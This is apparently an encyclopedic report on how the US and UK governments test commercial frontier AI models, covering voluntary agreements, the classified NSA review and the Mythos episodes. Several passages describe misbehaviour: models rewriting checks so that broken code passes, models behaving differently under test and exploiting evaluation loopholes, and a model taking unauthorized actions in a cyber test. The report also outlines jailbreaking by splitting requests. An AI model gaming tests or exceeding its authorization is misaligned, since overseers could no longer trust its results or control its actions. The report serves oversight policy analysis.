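# Government Monitoring of Commercial AI Models for Vulnerabilities

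## What government monitoring of AI models is

Government monitoring of commercial AI models is the testing, inspection and auditing that states carry out, or require others to carry out, on AI models built by private companies. It focuses on frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time. Officials look for security flaws, dangerous abilities and failures to behave as the developer intended. The first state bodies for this work date from November 2023, and governments still differ on whether testing should be voluntary or required by law.

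To test car safety, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls. It publishes the results and sets national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with the American approach to AI, which largely leaves the industry to police itself. A car regulator can also buy the finished car, whereas only the developer has an AI model before its release. The developer can keep changing the model after release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a test result may therefore become misleading within days or weeks.

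### Three things a state may look for

The word "vulnerability" has two meanings in this field. A model vulnerability is a weakness in an AI model or its safeguards that lets someone make it behave in ways its developer meant to prevent. A software vulnerability is a flaw in ordinary software, such as a web browser, that an attacker can exploit. A model can have weaknesses of its own and also be very good at finding flaws in other people's code, and a government needs different tests to assess each.

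Tests for model vulnerabilities target the safeguards, which are the training, filters and account checks that stop a deployed model from giving dangerous help. For example, a user who is refused malicious code might split the request into small steps that each look harmless, then put the answers together. An input that defeats the safeguards in this way is called a jailbreak, and playing the attacker to find such inputs is called red-teaming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, jailbreaking had become harder by the end of 2025, but rephrasing a request or breaking it up still sometimes worked. Fixing a jailbreak is up to the developer, who can retrain the model or add a filter.

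The model's own hacking ability is a separate matter. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the flaw would have let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it remotely. The flaw was in OpenBSD, not in the model, so OpenBSD's maintainers had to repair it. In such a case, a government wants to learn how strong the model's hacking ability is, who will be able to use it and how much time defenders have to prepare.

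Safety failures, such as deceiving the user or acting outside an assigned task, do not require an attacker. Suppose a company tells a model to repair a program until it passes a set of automatic checks, and the model rewrites the checks. The program then passes but is still broken. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related problem for testers, which is that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. A jailbreak that works in testing will probably work in real use, but good behavior in testing is weaker evidence because the model may behave differently once it is in use.

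The three also compound one another. For example, a weak safeguard matters far more on a model that can break into an operating system than on one that writes poor code.

### How developers make a model, and when a state can look

A developer first collects and cleans a huge body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data and stores them in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model with further examples and rewards for good answers, and developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They add filters and other software, use the product inside the company or sell access to it, and keep updating it. Most developers keep the training data,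 methods, code and weights secret, along with many of their own test results. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone can download their weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know least about models that a company uses only internally.

A government can step in at several points in a model's development and use. During training, officials can ask what data and methods a company is using and what its own early tests show, but there may be no finished model to test. Before release, they can run a pre-deployment evaluation, while the developer can still delay the launch or strengthen the safeguards. These evaluations get the most political attention, but their results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. After release, testers can examine the product customers have. They need nobody's permission to test an open-weight model,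 but a government that finds a serious flaw in one cannot have it recalled, because copies are already in circulation. After an incident, investigators can work backwards from a known harm to its cause, which gives them a definite question to answer, but it is too late to prevent that harm.

### Five arrangements

Under a voluntary agreement, a company lets a government body test its models. American officials have relied on such agreements from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

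In a classified review, security agencies test a model against criteria that the public cannot see. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up such a review for models with advanced hacking abilities. Participation is also voluntary, so the American system combines voluntary testing with classified review, though either could exist without the other.

When a law gives a government the power to inspect AI models, companies are legally required to cooperate. For example, the European Union's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and seek fines for non-compliance. An office gains little from this power if its staff cannot interpret the information they receive.

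A law can instead require the company to hire a private auditor, as company law does for financial accounts. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outsiders using deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They favor private auditors partly because a government may lack the expertise and agility to do everything itself. Their proposal has a familiar problem, which is that an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

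Licensing is the strictest approach. A developer may not release a covered model until the state grants permission, so a slow or undecided official can delay the launch, whereas a voluntary scheme with a fixed window lets the company release the model when the window ends. The Congressional Research Service reads Executive Order 14409 as stopping short of licensing. But governments also have powers they acquired for other purposes, and in June 2026 the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

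### From "safety" to "security"

Britain founded the first of the specialized bodies, the AI Safety Institute, on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute was to test frontier models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes its mission as minimizing surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The United States announced its own institute, within NIST, the same week. It would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, and its duties would include work on standards for testing and for authenticating AI-generated content, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial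 Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).

Both bodies changed their names in 2025. In February the British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and gained a new team on criminal misuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI would test for "demonstrable risks", assess foreign models for hidden backdoors, and resist foreign rules that it considered burdensome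 for American companies.

The Congressional Research Service sees a shift in American policy from safety, meaning building human values into AI, toward security, meaning protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. It is less clear how much the testers' daily work changed. Peter Kyle, the British minister who announced the institute's new name, said in the same statement that its work "won't change", and the institute's chair said that security had been the focus from the start. However, the British program dropped social harms such as bias, and work on weapons and hacking became central in both countries. Neither country's renaming announcement mentions deception or loss of control, but NIST has since published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

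The American body, which had been called CAISI since June 2025, changed its name again in autumn 2026. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". By October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the earlier name is still handier. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the body's duties in nearly the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

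The US AI testing agency's position in government is changing more than its duties. The White House planned to bring in three of its senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), and by November the agency had no permanent director. Its annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's, ABC News reported.

### Why 2026 raised the stakes

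Until 2026, governments could treat expert hacking by AI models mostly as a future risk. On 7 April that year, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that would let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave access to partners including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix vulnerabilities first.

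Outside checks matter here because a company that announces an alarming ability is also advertising its product. In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported on a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all of them from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real, about 91 percent, but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094, or 62 percent. The model overstated the severity of some flaws but seldom reported flaws that weren't real. UK AISI also found that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks from beginning to end.

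Governments' worry extended beyond Anthropic, which expected other developers to build equally capable models soon and admitted that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Anthropic had been discussing Mythos with American officials since before the announcement. Executive Order 14409 followed within two months, and SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) used Mythos as an example of the kind of model the order covers. By October, Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks.

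### What testers gain and developers risk

A tester with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the tester inspect the model's internals, such as its weights and the activity of its layers.

Testers learn more with deeper access to a model, but that access also exposes more of what developers protect. Nearly every dispute about monitoring involves this trade-off. The argument for deeper access is that nobody can try every possible input to a model, so a tester who sees only the outputs will miss rare failures. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Companies have opposed deeper access. Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021, maintained that there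 would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

The developers' fear is still well founded. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's weights are the most valuable secret because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying and remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues both think careful arrangements can reduce the danger, such as having testers work on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Executive Order 14409 likewise makes early access subject to confidentiality and intellectual-property terms.

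Those terms bind only the people who sign them, so they don't prevent theft. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. A theft from the testers of a model like Mythos would harm far more people than just the developer's shareholders.

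## Voluntary testing agreements in the United States and Britain

Several companies have repeatedly given outside testers access to unreleased models since 2024, although doing so is risky and no law requires it. They do this partly because government testers know things a private company cannot easily find out. For example, most of the people who know which details matter in building a nuclear weapon work for a government. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic credited governments with deep expertise in national security fields such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. Cooperating also makes it easier for a company to argue that it doesn't need to be regulated.

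### One agreement from signing to release

The main American agreements are memoranda of understanding, in which two parties record what they intend to do, usually without creating legally enforceable duties. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed one in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI) to arrange access to their models before and after release.

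Testers also need permission to attack the model. A customer who tries to jailbreak a commercial model usually breaks the company's terms of service and may lose the account. In slides from March, NIST (2026) listed a waiver of those terms among the things CAISI gets from a memorandum, so that its staff can jailbreak models and probe them for security problems.

Next the company provides the model, and the version it provides determines what the testers can learn. Suppose an official wants to know whether a model could break into a power company's network. The version meant for customers refuses to try, which shows that the safeguards caught that request but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. Officials can find that out by testing a version without safeguards. To test the safeguards themselves, they need the protected version, and it helps to know how the protections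 work. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave government researchers early safeguards, internal security information and data on its classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers.

CAISI then runs automated tests of general abilities such as software engineering and mathematics. It works with other agencies to assess what the model can do in hacking, chemistry and biology. It also tries new attacks on models that work as agents.

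Government testers report their results to the company in confidence. This keeps a working jailbreak from spreading while the company fixes the weakness, but the public may never learn what the testers found. The company decides what to do about each finding, and it may conclude that the weakness is tolerable. According to Ticong, Anthropic changed its defenses in response to what government testers told it.

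The company decides when to release the model. Nothing in NIST's published descriptions of the agreements indicates that CAISI can postpone a launch. Testing can continue after release.

### The American agreements since 2024

The 2024 agreements outlasted the administration that signed them. When they were signed, NIST said they were for research on how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks and how to reduce those risks. It planned to work closely with the British institute to give the two companies feedback. NIST lists a joint pre-deployment evaluation by the American and British institutes among its early work.

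On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 policy program. A spokesperson confirmed that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. National security is much more prominent in the 2026 announcement than in the 2024 one. The agreements are now also meant to inform the government about international competition in AI.

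A day earlier, news outlets had reported that the White House was considering an executive order on cybersecurity and on clearing new models before release. That prospect may have encouraged companies to sign milder, voluntary agreements.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, roughly two a month since the first agreements, including some of advanced models that had not been released. The announcement does not list the models or separate tests done before release from those done after, so outsiders cannot tell how often CAISI examined a model while its developer could still easily change it. NIST also reported that developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that testers had access to more than the finished product.

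The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where officials can draw on secret knowledge, such as how a real weapon works, without showing the test questions to people who lack clearance. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so it relies on partners for classified work. The National Security Agency (NSA) has the central role in the separate review under Executive Order 14409.

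CAISI works with many of these partners through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, TRAINS began in November 2024 with members from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Their experts design new tests, carry out joint risk assessments and red-team models in areas ranging from nuclear and biological weapons to critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

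Under the arrangement, a developer deals with one office instead of ten. According to NIST, one of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to the national security community for use in its own missions. A company that hands over a model to make its product safer is therefore also informing agencies that may want to use the model's abilities or defend against them.

### CAISI's small budget and weak position

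CAISI does this work on a very small budget. ABC News put its annual budget at $10 million, while *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, gives about $15 million for 2026. The figures are compatible because Congress appropriated $10 million and CAISI is also spending a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund over two years. According to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Together with ABC News' comparison, that puts British funding at roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

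The difference may show in the published test results. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, each company published a document describing the tests on its models. According to Transformer, both documents list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is imperfect evidence, because CAISI reports to companies in confidence and a company can choose which findings to publish. CAISI does seem to have skilled staff. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety.

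CAISI is weaker politically than technically. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. Chris Fall replaced him. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website that detailed the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By November CAISI again had no permanent director.

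In the same month, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have examined the models days earlier, but Transformer concludes that its evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Officials had the technical advice they needed for a well-founded decision but were not required to use it.

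No statute sets out CAISI's duties. A bill before the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write its role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that a House rule allowed the bill to authorize. That would make it harder for an administration to abolish CAISI and might help CAISI recruit. It would not by itself oblige the White House to listen to CAISI or give CAISI the power to demand a model from a developer.

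### Britain's institute

UK AISI has more money and better connections than its US counterpart, but no more legal power over developers. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Because it is part of a ministry and not a regulator, it has no powers of its own to demand information or impose fines. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release.

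UK AISI says it works with AI companies to help governments better understand the risks of AI and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. The security help gives companies something in return for access. According to Ticong, Anthropic let government researchers examine systems at several stages of development, including configurations it never offered to the public.

The institute appears to have more influence within the British government than CAISI has in Washington. It contributes to the work of regulators and collaborates with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on defending computer networks. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ has served as its interim director. These links make ministers more likely to hear about a dangerous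 finding, but they do not help the institute obtain a model that a company declines to share.

In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, which would go well beyond testing. It would ban building superintelligent AI in Britain and require ministers to monitor and limit systems that might lead to it. It is a private member's bill, and these seldom become law without government support. As Jones describes it, the bill mainly governs what companies may build in Britain, while the institute's immediate problem is getting access to models built in California.

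### Anthropic withholds a model

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of its most capable model for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving UK AISI access. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organizations did get access.

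Anthropic gave no public explanation for leaving the institute out. In its launch announcement, it said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to a set of US organizations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. An explanation came from the US government later that month. According to Politico reporting cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and justified the policy "because they're American companies".

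This policy probably explains Anthropic's decision. The official said it applied to every new frontier model. Yet UK AISI had tested the previous version, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organizations. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out. Perhaps American officials had finished with Astra by then, or perhaps they applied the policy unevenly. There was also friction over testing. In August, UK AISI had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cyber test, and Anthropic responded by pausing some external cyber evaluations. The company did not say whether the pause was related to Mythos 5.1.

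The British government avoided a public quarrel. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with industry, including Anthropic, and cited the Astra test. In private, officials worried that American companies were becoming protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears that only the US government would review frontier models. Those fears grew after 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the White House request also covered these models.

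Commentators outside government disagreed about what had gone wrong. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the refusal a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organization, thought the refusal was only the beginning. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and might see British testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called a British strategy that depends on UK AISI for more than another two years "unserious".

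The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without conflict with the administration (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that testing before release would continue, and said that his government had worked closely with Washington to keep it. He was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

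That caution seems justified. Narayan obtained the reversal by persuasion, and a future White House request could undo it just as quickly.

### How well voluntary testing works

The clearest advantage of voluntary agreements is speed. The United States signed its first two within ten months of announcing its institute, and later rewrote them without asking Congress. The bill to establish CAISI in law had only reached a House committee by late June 2026. Models improve within months, so a government that had waited for legislation would have missed testing several generations of them.

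Supporters can also argue that companies share more useful material when they do so voluntarily. Models without safeguards, early versions and details of how filters work are all sensitive, and a company is more willing to share them if it trusts the testers and expects useful advice. If the law required access, its lawyers might look for ways to disclose as little as possible. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because neither country has compelled access on the same scale. A law could also set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more.

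The expertise of UK AISI's staff is a reason to have government testers, but it does not show that testing should be voluntary, because the staff would know just as much about hacking if developers had to let them test their models.

One weakness of voluntary testing is that developers can refuse it. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote after the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute relying on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent testing. He is right that the institute lacks power, but a British law might not have helped in this case. Britain could make testing a condition of offering a model to British customers, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to organizations in the United States. If the White House had turned its request into an order, a company might also have had to choose between disobeying its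 own government and leaving the British market.

Even a willing developer decides which version of a model testers receive, when they receive it, and how much they learn about its safeguards. NIST mentions no minimum testing period in its announcements. If a model arrives three days before launch, testers can run their automatic checks, but they have little time for the slow work of combining small weaknesses into a serious attack, and the developer has little time to fix what they find. Testing after launch can still uncover problems, as Ticong notes, but customers are already using the model by then.

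Neither institute can stop a release, even if its findings are alarming. Each can warn the company and its own government, and a company that cares about its reputation will often listen. The agreements therefore work better with developers already inclined to be careful than with one determined to launch. When the US government cut off access to a model in June 2026, it used export controls.

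## The classified pre-release review in the United States

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second voluntary way for American officials to test unreleased models. Unlike CAISI's agreements, this review focuses on hacking and gives the main role to the NSA, the agency that spies on foreign communications and helps defend the military's networks.

### Section 3 of the order

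Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to build the review: the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). They had to consult the Commerce Department (through NIST) and White House officials, including the national cyber director.

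Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmark, a set of tests that scores models on their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this designation after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency. Commerce has a say in designing the process, but the order does not name it among those the director must consult about a designation.

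Secrecy makes the benchmark harder to game and protects any secret attack methods its tasks draw on. But developers can't run a secret test on their own models, so clause (b) lets them ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. The agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model qualifies without learning which abilities put it over the threshold.

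Clause (b) also lets developers give the government access to a covered model, on confidentiality terms, for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and software firms on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. The window closes when the first partners get the model, although The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described the review as coming before public release. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within its terms.

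Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together, and the order contains no criteria for the choice. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. Under the order, the government helps choose who gets early access, whereas Anthropic announced its early-access program for Mythos Preview as its own.

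Clause (c) states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The protection is limited because the clause applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company under pressure to delay a launch could cite clause (c) in public but could not sue to enforce it. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that the administration could not lawfully have set up a licensing system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. On that reading, clause (c) did not reduce the president's powers.

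Section 3 also attaches no consequences to the results. There is no pass mark, and developers do not have to fix what the reviewers find before releasing the model.

### How the draft changed

The White House considered a stronger system first. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the administration might give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release. The signed order is close to what some officials preferred, a system in which the government would see new models first but could not block them.

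By 20 May the plan was a voluntary framework for developers to tell the government about new releases, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). The draft asked for models 90 days before public release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and others wanted closer to 14 days. They argued that a three-month review would hold back American models while foreign competitors released theirs freely. These details come from PixelMind AI, a news aggregator summarizing Axios, so the 14-day figure especially is weakly sourced. Trump called off a planned signing on 21 May and signed a narrower order in private twelve days later, The Next Web reported.

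Thirty days is much closer to what the companies had asked for than to the draft's 90, but the two periods are measured differently. The draft's 90 days reportedly ended at public release, while the final 30 days end at release to trusted partners. If partners then use a model for two months before its public release, and officials keep their access during that time, the government would still have about 90 days with the model before the public gets it. The order leaves unclear whether officials keep access after the 30 days.

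There was also disagreement over who should do the testing. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyberdefense. He thought the Commerce Department should also have a role, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). The final order included Commerce among the bodies to consult. In a policy paper released the day the order was signed, OpenAI went further and asked for Commerce's CAISI, not the NSA, to evaluate frontier models, SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported.

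### The August framework

The order left the working details to a framework due by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", but the administration would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia on 4 August. The White House decided not to publish the framework, so nearly everything known about its contents comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

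Even the companies at the briefing may not know the text well. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent back edits in late July, but Semafor reported on the day of the briefing that the companies had yet to see details. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) later gave an account that fits both reports fairly well. It reported that companies had marked up a draft, but that officials showed them the final document only at the meeting and did not let them scan or photograph it. In September, some of the firms that are supposed to follow the framework were still working largely from memory.

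Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest description of the review, based on accounts from several people whom officials had briefed. They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the planned release. Reviewers would keep the models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

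A preference for near-final versions means that the results apply to the product people will use, but also that the government sees the model late, when changes are hardest to make. A developer can add a filter in the last weeks before a launch but is unlikely to retrain the model.

The same sources told Axios that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but did not make clear whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took the phrase to suggest that a developer's own staff would have to stop or reduce their use of the model while officials examined it. If so, this may be the most demanding part of the framework, because developers could lose a month of internal use of a new model and their engineers would find it harder to reproduce and fix whatever the reviewers found. The phrase could instead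 refer to government employees, in which case the limit is just another security measure, like the access logs.

The framework leaves out open-weight models and reportedly states that it does not restrict them once they are released. This makes some sense because the review takes place before release and depends on cooperation. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the talks as saying that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that". Nolan points out that the exclusion still removes from review the models that worry Washington most, such as those of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. An American company could easily show officials a model before publishing its weights, but companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit one. Mitchell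 (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told industry they were considering an extension to open-weight models.

Several key terms had no clear definition. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework "operationalized" what counts as state of the art and as a sufficient national security risk but did not define either one. Companies also did not know how to start the process, how long a review would take or who would have access to their models. In September, one of Axios' sources said the government's definition of a covered frontier model amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean". This is probably not a problem for the leading developers, since their newest models obviously qualify, but a company a few months behind them can't tell whether the framework applies to it. It would have to ask whether its model meets the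 NSA's classified threshold, which could settle the question.

### How voluntary the review is

In June 2026, while officials were still designing the framework, White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI had planned to open to everyone. On 26 June, OpenAI released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said publicly that it was doing so at the government's request. Two weeks earlier, export controls had forced Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 ended on 8 July.

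The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the framework voluntary "in name only", because every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses a request. The center is progressive, but people on the right have reached the same conclusion. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". *What Should Be Done*, a post on the Foundation for American Innovation's site, had made a similar argument in June.

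The White House rejects this description. When news outlets reported that it had cleared GPT-5.6 for release, an official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release since before the action against Anthropic. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that a limited release at the government's request was "not our preferred long term model".

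The official described the law correctly, but the critics are probably right about how the system works in practice. OpenAI changed a planned launch at the government's request. In one respect, an informal request is worse for a company than a licensing requirement, because a licensing law would normally state what a developer has to show and let it challenge a refusal in court. OpenAI had neither protection when it agreed to hold back GPT-5.6.

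### Which models have gone through review

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". He said that many conversations were under way with frontier developers but named no companies, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Kosiba did not specify what he meant by "access", which could mean using a model through the company's ordinary service, running a copy on a government network or testing an unreleased version. He also did not say whether any developer had yet submitted a model under the framework.

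The best evidence that the government has reviewed a particular model concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 2 September, Altman called the administration's voluntary review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI released the model the next day. The order is aimed at models like Astra, which, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The overview describes internal and external jailbreak testing but does not mention the government's review, so it is unclear whether the NSA designated Astra as a covered model, how long officials had it, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

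Officials may have reviewed other models that month. The White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until American tests were finished, which implies that some testing was under way or planned. That testing could have been CAISI's work under its own agreements, the NSA's, or both.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Neither the NSA nor any developer appears to have publicly named a designated model since then.

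### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

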